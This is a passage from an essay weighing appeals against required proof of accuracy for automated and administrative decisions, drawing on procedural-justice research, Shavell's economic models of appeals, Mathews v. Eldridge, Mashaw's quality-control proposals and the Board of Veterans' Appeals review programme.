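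I think testing still has some use here. A tester could submit the same post twice and check whether the system gives the same answer, without taking a view on what counts as hate speech. Many cases are also clear under almost anyone's definition.

A bigger difficulty is that in most appeals the reviewer decides only whether the post broke the rule, and Latour's main objection was to the rule itself.

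People do use appeals to raise that kind of objection. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, read the appeals that participants in an online experiment wrote against moderation decisions. The participants disputed the decisions, but also objected to the goal of moderating content, to automation and to the inconsistency of the whole system. A reviewer with authority over one post can do nothing about most of these objections. Abiri argues that even Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that publishes reasoned opinions on the company's moderation, can help justify how Meta moderates speech but not why Meta should have the power to do it.

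So the argument is strongest where people disagree about the standard, but only if the appeal route lets them challenge it, which few existing routes do.

### The argument applied to a loan

A loan is different because the borrower either repays or does not. But the outcome lies in the future, and nobody ever observes it if the bank refuses the loan. A defender of the argument could therefore argue that a fair hearing may be the most anyone can offer Aisha, since no reviewer can look up whether she would have repaid her mortgage.

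That may be true of Aisha, but it is not true of the bank's refusals as a whole. The bank could lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse and count how many repay. Suppose two lenders each refuse 100 applicants, of whom 10 would have repaid at the first lender and 60 at the second. Both lenders offer the same impartial hearing, in which a reviewer reverses a refusal if the file contains a mistake. If all the files are accurate, every appeal fails. The argument then applies equally to both lenders, although the second turns away six times as many people who would have repaid.

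An applicant at the second lender could object that its score predicts repayment badly. To win, she would need evidence about the system as a whole, so someone would need to have collected data on the other 99 people.

The argument therefore fails on the question of who will repay. It does better on the questions of value in a lending decision, such as how much risk to accept, because applicants have a reasonable claim to dispute those. A hearing would also help Aisha, whose file contains a mistake. But it would help her by correcting the facts, so a defender of appeals who relies on her case is arguing about accuracy again.

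### What people accept after a fair hearing

There is also a psychological case for appeals. Since the 1970s, researchers on procedural justice have studied how people judge the way an authority reaches a decision. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler brought the early work together in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). Its main finding is that people accept a loss more readily if they think the process was fair. Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) drew on interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents and found that their views of the police and courts depended heavily on whether they felt fairly treated, and less on whether they got what they wanted.

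People in these studies care about having a chance to speak, a neutral decision-maker, respectful treatment and an explanation. According to *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021), they also find an appeal less fair if the original decision-maker hears it than if someone new does. Even a thorough audit offers an individual none of this, so *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) predicts that job applicants will value an independent bias audit less than an appeal.

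But a hearing can have these effects without changing anything. In an experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990), an experimenter set work targets for students. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter fixed the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

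Robert MacCoun, who reviewed this research in 2005, called procedural fairness a double-edged sword. People who feel an authority has heard them are more willing to cooperate with it, and an authority can exploit this by giving them a hearing without changing the outcome.

Research in other areas suggests that MacCoun's worry is realistic. Vaccaro (2020), in *Configuration and control in social media systems*, found that giving people settings to control their news feed made them more satisfied whether or not the settings worked. Abiri cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that respondents in China saw government policies as more legitimate when the policies took a proper legal form, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights. This held even for online censorship. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to speak, had a larger effect.

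### Experiments on automated decisions

Most of the classic research concerns human authorities, and an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that appeals against software may not have the same effect. They compared several designs of appeal against social media moderation with a version that offered no appeal, and measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy participants found the system and how much control they felt they had. None of the appeal designs did better than no appeal on any of these measures, so the appeals did not appear to placate participants.

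Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, got a different result with a loan. Their 267 participants each read one of 24 versions of a story about Kim, a fictional applicant whose loan a bank had refused using an automated system. The versions varied in whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked cases in which the system had low confidence, whether the loan was for a house or a holiday, and what kind of appeal Kim had, if any. Kim either could not appeal, could object and add information for the same decision-maker to consider, or could have a new human reviewer decide afresh on the original information.

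Participants then rated the procedure from −3 to 3 on seven statements. Offering an appeal clearly raised the average rating and accounted for about 14 percent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Human oversight of the original decision made no detectable difference.

However, one of the seven statements was about whether Kim could get the decision corrected, and the appeal had by far its largest effect there, at 46 percent on the same measure. To some extent participants were just reporting that their version of the story had an appeal in it. The ratings for voice and influence are closer to what procedural justice theory is about:

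| Average rating (−3 to 3) | No appeal | New information, same decision-maker | New human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim had a voice in the process | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim had influence over the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

The appeals helped, but every figure is below zero, so on average participants still did not think that Kim had a say. Many wanted something closer to a conversation, and 47 of them asked for a way to discuss the decision with a human.

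Participants also rated the two kinds of appeal about equally fair overall, although one of them sent Kim back to the decision-maker that had just refused the loan. That version also let Kim add information, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of returning to the same decision-maker. In an earlier experiment by Lyons and colleagues, each participant saw several kinds of appeal, and people preferred the kind that allowed new information. People may notice differences between appeals mainly when they can compare them, and someone refused a loan usually sees only one.

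The larger limitation is that Kim had not yet used the appeal. The legitimacy argument requires evidence about people who appeal, lose and accept the result, but participants in this experiment were outsiders judging an appeal that might happen. They might also have been less generous if the bank had refused them personally.

In a follow-up study, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) examined the human's role but not appeals. They interviewed 21 people who let out property to holidaymakers, then ran an experiment with 223 participants about a city that uses software to find illegal holiday lets. Participants thought a human working with the software was more able and more benevolent than the software alone. The human's presence also seemed to make the process feel fairer indirectly, by improving participants' view of the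 decision-maker. In the 2023 loan study, by contrast, human oversight had no effect, possibly because the human stepped in only when the system was unsure.

The finding that most challenges the legitimacy argument comes from content moderation. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) compared decisions by contractors, algorithms, expert panels and juries of users. It found that whether people agreed with a decision affected how legitimate they thought it was more than the process behind it did. The legitimacy argument relies on a fair process to make up for the lack of an agreed answer in cases like these. If people judge the process largely by whether they like its decisions, it will not reconcile many of the people who lose to the outcome.

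### Felt fairness and effective contestation

Defenders of the argument can answer most of this well by pointing out that Pettit's claim was about whether people can contest power effectively, not how they feel about it. A slave who is content with the master is still a slave. Likewise, a borrower who feels better after a sham hearing is still at the lender's mercy, and a user who resents a fair hearing may have no grounds for complaint. So MacCoun's objection counts against sham hearings but not real ones. For the same reason, the null result from Vaccaro and colleagues doesn't weaken the argument, though the positive result from Yurrita and colleagues doesn't support it either.

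Abiri can make this reply less easily, because Abiri defines legitimacy as what the public believes and so cannot set public opinion aside. But Abiri does not accept every way of winning that belief, and warns that when appeals never change anything, people learn to see process as a performance.

This reply requires someone to say what makes contestation effective, which satisfaction surveys cannot show. One answer is that an appeal route is effective if objections succeed when they should. That seems right for loans, but then someone must again prove that the process works, this time by checking a sample of appeals against the facts. This might still be an improvement, since there are fewer appeals than decisions, but it would not reveal anything about the people who never appealed.

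Another answer is that contestation is effective if people have a fair chance to change how the decider uses its power, including the rules it applies. This standard suits disputes over what counts as hate speech or need, where there is no agreed answer to check reviewers' decisions against. It is also a high standard, and platforms' appeals seem to fall well short of it. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2025) describes the barriers that activists, sex educators and others met when they tried to recover accounts and posts through automated appeals, and reports gaps that left room for discrimination.

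Facebook once required people to use their real names, and its automated checks repeatedly suspended the accounts of Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, one of them, Lance Brown Eyes, got his name back by appealing, and many others appealed too, but Facebook changed the checks only after the community went to the press. His successful appeal is all he could ask for on a narrow view, but on Pettit's view he and the others still lacked effective contestation, because Facebook could go on treating people like them in the same way until bad publicity made it stop.

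## The case that appeals are a cheaper way to correct errors

Another defence of appeals is based solely on correcting mistakes cheaply. Checking every decision carefully costs a lot, and most decisions don't need it. A bank or agency could decide quickly and accept that some decisions will be wrong, as long as the people affected appeal and a reviewer corrects the mistakes. If this works, a lender has less reason to prove in advance that its system is accurate, because the people it refuses will find the errors.

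### How much procedure a decision deserves

American courts have used a version of this reasoning since the 1970s. In 1972 a state agency reviewed the case of a man named Eldridge, who had received disability benefits for four years. It sent him a questionnaire, got reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and concluded that he was no longer disabled. People rather than software made this decision. Eldridge disputed it in writing, but the payments stopped. He could have had a hearing afterwards, but he sued for the right to one beforehand, which the Supreme Court had granted to welfare recipients in 1970.

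He lost. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), Justice Lewis Powell wrote that courts should weigh three things when they decide how much procedure the government owes someone:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to take it wrongly, and how far more procedure would reduce that risk
- what the extra procedure would cost the public

Powell reasoned that Eldridge would get full back pay if he won later, so he risked only going without the money in the meantime. Unlike welfare, which goes to people with almost nothing else to live on, disability benefits do not depend on need. Powell also thought the risk of error was fairly low, because whether someone is disabled was a "sharply focused and easily documented" question that depended mostly on medical reports, and claimants could already see their files and answer the agency's reasons before the payments stopped.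 Hearings for everyone would be expensive, and the money might come out of other people's benefits.

The Court gave no formula, but an example with numbers shows its logic. Suppose a hearing beforehand costs $500 and prevents one wrongful cut-off in every 20 cases. If a wrongful cut-off does $6,000 of harm, each hearing prevents $300 of harm on average, which is less than it costs. If the harm is $20,000, because the person has no other income, each hearing prevents $1,000 on average and is worth holding.

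Powell wanted procedures to suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", and Eldridge may have been an exception. Justice William Brennan noted in dissent that after the benefits stopped, the family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and had to sleep in one bed, which back pay would not have undone. A final decision after a hearing took more than a year at the time, so an error in a rough first decision could do a lot of damage before anyone corrected it.

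### Why the wrongly refused might be the ones who appeal

*Mathews* covers how much procedure to offer, but not why the people affected, rather than the agency, should choose which decisions get a second look. The economist Steven Shavell gave a reason in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). People who lose a case often know whether the decision was wrong. If they appeal only when it was wrong, reviewers can spend their time on errors without having to search for them. Making first decisions more carefully, by contrast, costs extra in every case, including the many that would have been right anyway.

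Shavell's model of court appeals also applies to refused applications. A person appeals if the chance of a reversal times its value is more than the appeal costs. Suppose a reversal is worth $1,000, and reviewers reverse 80 percent of wrong refusals and 10 percent of right ones. Someone wrongly refused expects to gain $800 from an appeal, and someone rightly refused expects $100. If appealing costs between $100 and $800 in money, time and trouble, only the wrongly refused will appeal.

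Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (2003) states the condition in general terms. Let *g* be the gain from a reversal, *q* the chance that reviewers reverse a wrong decision, *r* the chance that they reverse a right one, *a* the person's own cost of appealing, and *b* a fee. The two groups separate when

*rg* < *a* + *b* < *qg*

A negative *b* is a subsidy. If an appeal takes only $30 worth of people's time, a fee of $170 would deter those who were rightly refused. If it takes $900 worth, a subsidy of $500 would get those who were wrongly refused to appeal. Some fee or subsidy will always work as long as *q* is greater than *r*, so reviewers only have to reverse wrong decisions more often than right ones.

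The savings could be large. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 130 of them wrongly, and each review costs $300. Reviewing every refusal would cost $300,000 and correct 104 of the wrong refusals, but it would also reverse 87 correct ones. If the 130 wrongly refused people appeal and nobody else does, the lender would correct the same 104 for $39,000 without reversing any correct refusals.

Shavell also argues that the first decision should be less accurate when people can appeal. In the example, a wrong refusal that nobody can appeal does $1,000 of harm. If an appeal takes $200 of the applicant's time and $300 of the reviewer's, and leaves a 20 percent chance of the original harm, the expected cost of a wrong refusal is $500 plus $200, or $700. It makes sense to spend less on preventing a $700 problem than a $1,000 one. This is the clearest version of the claim that appeals can substitute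 for accuracy, but it justifies only somewhat less accurate first decisions, and working out how much less accurate still requires knowing *q*.

### Appeals as a threat

A decider who expects appeals might also make fewer mistakes in the first place. Shavell's *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006) models a decider who wants to depart from the right answer, and people who will appeal if the departure harms them by more than the cost of an appeal. The decider can predict this, and departs only as far as possible without causing an appeal. In the simplest version of the model, nobody ever appeals, so maintaining the threat costs nothing.

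The decisions are still slightly wrong, however. Suppose an insurer owes each of 10,000 customers $5,000, and an appeal costs a customer $200. The insurer can pay everyone $4,800 and keep $2 million without provoking any appeals. Software would make this easy to do consistently, and the absence of complaints would make the system appear to work well.

Shavell compares the threat of appeal with random checks on decisions and finds that either can be the better choice. Random checks cost money even when every decision is right, but a random check would find the missing $200, which no customer has enough reason to pursue.

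### When people cannot tell that a decision was wrong

So far everyone in the example has known whether the lender was right to refuse them. Now suppose they know only that 13 percent of refusals are wrong. Each person's chance of a reversal is then 13 percent of 80 percent plus 87 percent of 10 percent, or 19.1 percent, so each expects to gain $191 from an appeal. Everyone appeals if an appeal costs $150, and nobody does if it costs $200.

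| For every 1,000 refusals, 130 of them wrong | Appeals | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals reversed | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People know, and an appeal costs them $200 | 130 | 104 | 0 | $39,000 |
| Nobody knows, and an appeal costs them $150 | 1,000 | 104 | 87 | $300,000 |
| Nobody knows, and an appeal costs them $200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |

No fee or subsidy can get only some of the refused applicants to appeal, because any amount that changes one applicant's decision changes everyone's. The lender therefore either reviews all its refusals, which appeals were supposed to avoid, or corrects none of them.

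Most people will have some idea of whether the lender made a mistake, without being certain. If they put the chance of a mistake at *p*, an appeal is worth $100 plus $700 times *p*. At a cost of $200, they will appeal if *p* is above about 14 percent. Someone who starts from the average of 13 percent needs only a small hint of a mistake, such as an unfamiliar debt in the lender's letter. But a letter with no such hints could stop every appeal.

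Shavell accepts that appeals work less well when people cannot recognise errors. His *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (2010) also reports that about three-quarters of appeals in American courts fail. That failure rate is hard to explain if only people who were wronged appeal, unless reviewers miss most of the errors.

In the experiment *School Choice with Appeals* (2026), participants appealed even without a good claim. The experiment compared two rules for assigning school places. Under the first, appeals could succeed only by luck, yet participants filed an average of between six and seven over ten rounds. Under the second, which often created valid claims, they filed about four. When the appeal stage left some outcomes to chance, 16 percent of appeals succeeded under the first rule and 46 percent under the second. Participants appealed more under the first rule because they had more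 opportunities to do so, not because the rule had treated more people wrongly.

Shavell suggests letting people who are unsure ask for a cheap preliminary review before they commit to a full appeal. If a $20 review reliably showed whether a refusal was wrong, each of the 1,000 people would gain $58 on average by asking for one, so they all would. But someone would then have to review every refusal, and the lender might as well have done that before refusing anyone.

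If people valued appeals mainly for correcting errors, they should want them more where errors are common. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* tested this with 1,919 American job seekers, who chose between pairs of hiring systems. Offering a human re-review after a rejection made people about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system. The effect was nearly the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10 or 30 percent of qualified applicants. This suggests that people may not do the calculation the model assumes. It doesn't show that appeals fail to correct errors, because participants did not know how well the re-review worked and were choosing a system, not deciding whether to appeal.

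### Who can afford to appeal

People who know they were wronged will appeal only if it is worth the trouble. With an 80 percent chance of success and a cost of $200, an appeal makes sense only if a reversal is worth more than $250, so smaller errors go uncorrected, however obvious they are. Appealing is also harder for some people than others, since filling in a form may take one person an hour and another a day off work. A single fee cannot separate people who were wronged from those who were not if appealing costs some of the first group $900 and some of the second $50.

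Property tax appeals in Cook County, Illinois, where the assessor uses an algorithm to value homes, suggest who drops out. *Fairness Drift* (2026) reports that appeals and the reductions they win rise steeply with property value. The model predicts this pattern if an appeal takes about the same effort for any home but saves more tax on an expensive one. The pattern does not mean that the errors were concentrated among expensive homes. The appeals gave some of the benefit of the assessor's switch to the algorithm back to owners who needed it less, but they did not undo the gains in fairness.

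Delay reduces what a reversal is worth. Continuing benefits until the appeal is over is one remedy, and it would have helped Eldridge, but it also gives people a reason to appeal when the agency was right. In the example, suppose that claimants who lose an appeal keep $400 of payments received in the meantime. A rightly refused claimant would then expect $460 from appealing, so a cost of $200 would no longer deter them. Powell likewise predicted that most people would use up their right to a hearing if payments continued until it was over. An agency that wants only wrongly refused claimants to appeal has to withhold their payments during the appeal, and some of them cannot manage without the money.

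### Reviewers who reason from the appeal itself

The model also works only if the reviewer can decide more accurately than the first decider. If an employee runs the same software on the same wrong file, a wrong refusal is no more likely to change than a right one. Then *q* equals *r*, and no cost of appealing can separate the two groups.

A good reviewer could also make appeals less useful for finding errors. Edward Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, objected that Shavell treats judges as automatons. If only wronged people appeal, a sensible judge should notice this and reverse every decision that is appealed. Once people realise that every appeal succeeds, those who were rightly refused will appeal too, and the judge can no longer infer from an appeal that the decision was wrong.

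Shavell answered that judges must decide on the record of the case and may not count the appeal itself as evidence. In his *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996), he adds that the law teachers he asked agreed it would be unseemly for a judge to do so. This is a reasonable answer for courts, but a bank's complaints team may have no such rule. If it refunds everyone who complains because complaints are usually justified, customers will find out. The team might also decide that most people who complain are trying their luck, and stop reading complaints carefully.

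### Wrongful approvals

Someone who gets a loan they should not have got will not appeal. Even a well-run appeals process therefore reveals at most one kind of error. Shavell makes this point about American disability and retirement benefits, where only the claimant can appeal, so the threat of an appeal does not discourage deciders from being too generous.

Judging an agency by its appeals might even encourage it to approve more doubtful claims, since that would reduce appeals and improve its record of reversals while making its decisions worse. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that the balance between kinds of error can show whose interests a system serves. A decider that makes many more errors in one direction may have designed the system for its own benefit, and they think this should trigger a duty to disclose more. Appeals cannot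 show that balance, because they contain no information about the people who got what they asked for.

How much this matters depends on who is harmed by a wrongful approval. A lender finds out about its bad loans when borrowers default, and it loses its own money, so it has a reason to look for those errors even without appeals. If an agency wrongly gives someone a driving licence, the person harmed may be a stranger who had no chance to contest the decision.

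### Software changes the cost comparison

Shavell preferred appeals over better first decisions because better decisions cost extra in every case. This is true of judges and loan officers, who need more time or training, but often not of software, because a lender that pays once to improve its scoring model gets the benefit in every later decision.

Suppose an improvement costs $100,000 and halves wrong refusals, from 130 per thousand refusals to 65. A lender that refuses 1,000 people would pay $100 per refusal. One that refuses a million would pay 10 cents per refusal and prevent 65,000 wrong refusals. Handling those 65,000 through appeals, at $500 each, would cost $32.5 million and leave 13,000 uncorrected, even if every wronged person appealed. The argument for relying on appeals instead of improving accuracy therefore gets weaker as the system gets bigger.

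This applies mainly to faults in the method. Improving the model won't correct the debt-to-income ratio in Aisha's file, because the mistake is in her data. Checking every applicant's data by hand would add a cost to every case, as Shavell assumed. Aisha already knows what she owes, so it is cheaper to show her the figure and let her object.

### Decisions that come close

Appeals are therefore most likely to correct errors cheaply when a decision rests on a simple fact that the person knows and can prove. If a camera system misreads a number plate and fines the wrong driver, the owner knows that the car was somewhere else, the photograph will probably settle it, and a refund next month is worth almost as much as one today. Much the same is true when an agency cuts someone's benefit because its software has the wrong wages on record, provided that the agency corrects the error before the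 claimant runs out of money. The appeal must also take little enough effort to be worth the sum at stake, since many people would pay a wrong $40 fine to avoid an afternoon of paperwork.

An insurer's refusal to cover medical treatment is a mixed case. The patient may not know whether the decision was wrong, but their doctor often does, and the stakes are high enough to justify an appeal. However, the patient is ill, and treatment that arrives three months late may help much less.

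The case for appeals is weaker when a lender refuses a loan because of predicted risk. An applicant may be sure she would repay, but careless borrowers often are too, and a reviewer with the same file has little to go on. The case is probably weakest for automated rejection of job applicants. The applicant does not know who else applied or how the software compared them, so she can hardly tell whether it made a mistake, and the employer may fill the job before anyone reviews her case.

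## The case that a system must be shown to work before it is used

An appeal starts after a decision, and only if the person affected suspects a mistake. The opposing position puts the first duty on the organisation, so a bank or agency should have proof that its system is accurate overall before using it on anyone. People who take this view can still want appeals, but they deny that a chance to appeal makes up for evidence the organisation never collected.

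### Mashaw's argument from welfare claims

Four years after the US Supreme Court gave welfare recipients a right to a hearing, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974) that fair hearings could not ensure accurate decisions. He thought agencies also owed claimants systematic quality control, which would not depend on anyone appealing. Officials rather than software decided the welfare claims he was writing about.

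He had already worked out the practical side for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies how other agencies operate. ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973), which Mashaw wrote, proposes three connected tasks for an agency:

- Set standards and methods for measuring how accurate, timely and fair its decisions are.
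- Apply them to its decisions continuously.
- Use the results to find out what needs to improve.

ACUS adopted the proposal in June 1973 and urged agencies to start work on statistical reporting immediately.

*Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) updated this work and explained why appeals are a poor guide to accuracy. Mashaw had called appeals "mysteriously selective". For example, an immigrant's decision to appeal may depend on whether the government is detaining them, and a right to bring a lawyer does little for someone who cannot pay for one. The agency also may not learn anything from having one case corrected on appeal. By the early 2000s, the Social Security Administration had noticed that its judges' decisions kept being sent back for largely the same reasons.

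Mashaw wanted agencies to check samples of their decisions instead of waiting for complaints. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims and gets 13 percent of the refusals wrong. If a careful reviewer checks 400 of them at random, the estimated error rate will fall between about 10 and 16 percent in 19 samples out of 20. The sample will contain roughly 52 wrong refusals. If 40 of those come from the same misreading of a medical rule, the agency probably has a fault in its guidance or training. If the errors have nothing in common, the agency should look for a more general cause, such as haste.

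Mashaw preferred checking a sample of cases even to checking every case, because he thought an agency that corrects all its mistakes one by one has less reason to ask why it keeps making them. Sampling has sometimes worked as he hoped. According to Ho and colleagues, when quality reviewers at the Social Security Administration found judges repeating certain errors, the agency traced the errors to ambiguous policies, which it then clarified.

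The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), an American legal blog, extends the argument to government databases. It discusses a Supreme Court case in which police arrested a man on a warrant that officials had withdrawn but left in their computer records. Someone in his position can show that his own record is wrong, but he cannot tell how many other withdrawn warrants are in the database, which a basic quality check could reveal.

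Software makes part of Mashaw's proposal easier to carry out. Before a scoring system affects anybody, an agency can run it on 10,000 old claims and compare the results with what careful reviewers decided. The agency cannot ask a new caseworker to decide that many claims before it hires her.

### Who has to prove what

To test a model, developers usually set aside some cases whose outcomes they know, run the model on them and count its errors. Huang and Grote explain that this gives a reliable estimate of future performance under certain conditions, mainly that the test includes enough cases and that future cases resemble them. The test doesn't require anyone to understand how the model reaches its results, so a lender cannot cite its system's opacity as a reason not to test it.

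Huang and Grote argue that developers and decision-makers bear the burden of proving that a system is reliable, while a person contesting a single decision bears the burden of finding an error in it. They add that the public is entitled to assurance that the experts' evidence exists and meets a proper standard.

Huang and Grote's distinction supports an argument about what should happen when nobody knows whether a system works, though they do not conclude that testing should replace contesting. An organisation that bears the burden of proof has to find out before it can use the system, but if the burden is on the people it refuses, every refusal stands until one of them proves it wrong. A system whose mistakes nobody can detect then looks the same as a system that makes none. The organisation chose the system, benefits from it and holds the records, so it seems fairer for the organisation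 to bear the risk of not knowing.

Testing a system before use is not enough, however. Huang and Grote warn that models often do well in testing and then fail in practice, for instance because the population has changed. A credit score tested on borrowers from years of low interest rates might do badly when rates rise. The organisation would have to keep testing, as Mashaw proposed for welfare agencies.

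### Errors that no single appellant can see

Even a well-informed applicant and a fair reviewer would miss some errors, because they show up only when someone compares many decisions. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 5 percent of reliable borrowers in one district and 10 percent in another. Each person it turns away gets one refusal letter, and the letters from the two districts look alike. Several of these people might win their appeals while the lender continues to wrongly refuse reliable borrowers at the same two rates the next year.

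A general audit could miss a high error rate in a small group. If the group receives 5 percent of all refusals, a random sample of 400 refusals will include about 20 of its members, too few to estimate the group's error rate reliably. Auditors can use stratified sampling to draw extra cases from such a group.

Conversely, an appeal can catch discrimination that group statistics miss. Huang and Grote point out that a model may perform similarly across groups and still discriminate against one person.

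Inconsistency is just as hard to see from a single case. Ho and colleagues cite two human judges who served the same population of claimants in the same American disability office. One granted 89 percent of claims and the other 19 percent. A claimant denied by the second judge would learn nothing about the first from the decision letter. Ho and colleagues caution that such a gap does not prove poor decision-making, since judges have some discretion, but it gives the agency good reason to investigate.

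A system can also predict the wrong thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and its users treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get the same predicted cost.

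One patient might receive $9,000 of treatment in a year while another with the same diabetes and heart disease receives $6,000 because she has trouble getting to appointments. Software that predicts costs will probably rank the second patient lower, although she may need the help more. An appeal would do her little good, because her records are accurate and the prediction that she will cost less may be correct. Finding the problem required comparing many patients' scores with how ill they were, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

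The software picked patients for a programme they had not applied to, so those it passed over had no reason to expect a letter and may not have known that there was a decision to appeal. Similarly, older users may not know that a platform never shows them a particular job advertisement.

Appeals also miss wrongful approvals, as Shavell noted. A random sample can include them, but an agency can misuse its power to choose which decisions to check. In the early 1980s the Social Security Administration began the Bellmon Review, which at first targeted judges who were especially inclined to grant benefits. Judges who know that only generous decisions attract attention have a reason to grant fewer claims. Ho and colleagues report that the programme led to lawsuits and a political backlash that ended it.

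### Correct by what standard

The Obermeyer study also poses a problem for people who demand proof that a system works. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same medical costs, so a developer who tested only how well the software predicted costs could have reported that it worked equally well for both groups.

Those who want proof before use can answer that someone should have tested the target too. The programme was meant for patients with serious health needs, and comparing the scores with patients' chronic illnesses would have shown that cost was a poor measure of need. Huang and Grote recommend this kind of check, known as construct validation, when developers predict something measurable in place of what they care about. They also give the example of software that uses a defendant's criminal history to predict whether they will offend again. This penalises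 people from heavily policed communities, whose offences are more likely to be recorded.

That answer works for the health programme because doctors and patients broadly agree on what the programme is for. If an insurer openly ran it to reduce spending, cost would be a sensible target, and the software predicts it well. A patient who says the help should go to the sickest people disagrees with the insurer about the programme's purpose. An accuracy figure can't settle that disagreement, just as it can't settle what counts as hate speech. Testing could still show how many seriously ill patients the insurer's choice leaves out, which both the patient and the insurer would need to know.

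Requiring proof that a system works therefore gives considerable power to whoever decides what counts as a correct answer. Under a testing duty like the AI Act's, the company that built the system makes that decision first.

### The veterans' board and its accuracy rate

An organisation can also meet a demand for proof with evidence that proves very little. The Board of Veterans' Appeals did this for years, with human judges and no automated decisions. The board hears appeals from American veterans over decisions on their benefits, mostly for disability. Veterans who lose there can go to a federal court.

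In 1998 the board set up a quality review programme much like the one Mashaw had proposed. A team of experienced lawyers checked a random sample of between 5 and 10 percent of draft decisions for legal errors. When they found one, they sent a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before the veteran received it.

Because the board chose the drafts at random, researchers could treat the programme as an experiment. If the reviews removed errors, reviewed decisions should have led to fewer appeals and court losses than unreviewed ones. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) analysed nearly 600,000 cases and found no appreciable effect on either. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020) added interviews with senior officials and internal documents from three federal agencies. The paper concluded that the board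 had used the programme to satisfy Congress and other overseers with an appearance of accuracy. One of the researchers, David Ames, had previously run the board's review office.

Throughout this period, the board reported excellent results. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho works, compares those results with what happened in court. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda 2023), testimony to Congress for the US Government Accountability Office, reported a similar gap several years later.

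| Source | The board's own accuracy rate | Appealed decisions that the court sent back |
|---|---|---|
| SIEPR, on cases from 2003 to 2016 | 91 to 95 percent | Nearly three-quarters of those the review team had passed as free of error |
| Curda, on 2019 to 2022 | 91.9 percent in 2022, for cases under a new appeals process | Over 80 percent, wholly or in part |

The court saw only the decisions that veterans chose to appeal, so the last column is not an error rate. Suppose the review team passes 92 percent of decisions, veterans appeal one in ten of those, and the court sends back three-quarters of the appeals. The court has then found fault with 7.5 percent of the decisions the team passed. The board's accuracy would be at most 85 percent, which is lower than 92 percent but far above the 25 percent implied by treating the share of appeals sent back as an error rate.

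The board may also have decided a returned case correctly. According to Curda, about three-quarters of the recorded reasons for returning cases were that the board had not adequately explained its findings. The board stresses that the court rarely reverses it outright. Court officials replied that when both sides agree to return a case, the department has generally acknowledged a factual or legal error, or more information is needed.

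The comparison between reviewed and unreviewed decisions is stronger evidence, because veterans chose which cases to appeal in both groups and the court applied the same standards to both. If the review team had been removing many of the errors that mattered to the court, a difference between the groups should have appeared in nearly 600,000 cases.

The board's narrow definition of an error partly explains this. Curda found that reviewers looked only for mistakes they considered "undebatable", and that most of the team and its chief had to agree on each one. In 2022 they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts, which gave the accuracy rate of 91.9 percent. Judges could ignore the memos, and the board did not track whether they had corrected anything. One official calculated the accuracy rate with nobody to check the work, and the board had lost the original data for two of the four years Curda's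 office examined.

Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues think the programme was probably ineffective by design. A stricter definition of error would have helped veterans but lowered the score the board reported to Congress.

The board's failure shows how easily an organisation can satisfy a demand for proof when it writes the test, marks it and publishes the result. Appeals to an outside court revealed the problem because they gave researchers something to compare with the board's score. The failure does not refute Mashaw, who wanted agencies to use what they found.

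Appeals also failed to find all the errors. Ho, Marcus and Ray report that in this research errors were about as common in decisions nobody appealed as in decisions overall. Ames and colleagues recommend combining outside intervention, oversight by the people with a stake in the decisions, and better internal management.

### What each side has to concede

A system could treat a whole group worse, or pursue the wrong target, without any appeal revealing it. Outside reviewers may also see only a small share of decisions. Gelbach and Marcus (2018), in *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, defend the role of federal courts in benefits cases but acknowledge that the courts review only about 3 percent of decisions by Social Security judges. Corrections can also come too late. According to SIEPR, a veteran's disputed claim took seven years on average to resolve, and an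 inspector general estimated that 7 percent of the cases closed in one quarter of 2016 were closed because the veteran had died.

Anyone who demands proof that a system works has to accept that even a very accurate one will make wrong decisions about some people, like Aisha, who will need to have them corrected. Huang and Grote object that individuals lose their role if society leaves the whole matter to independent testers.

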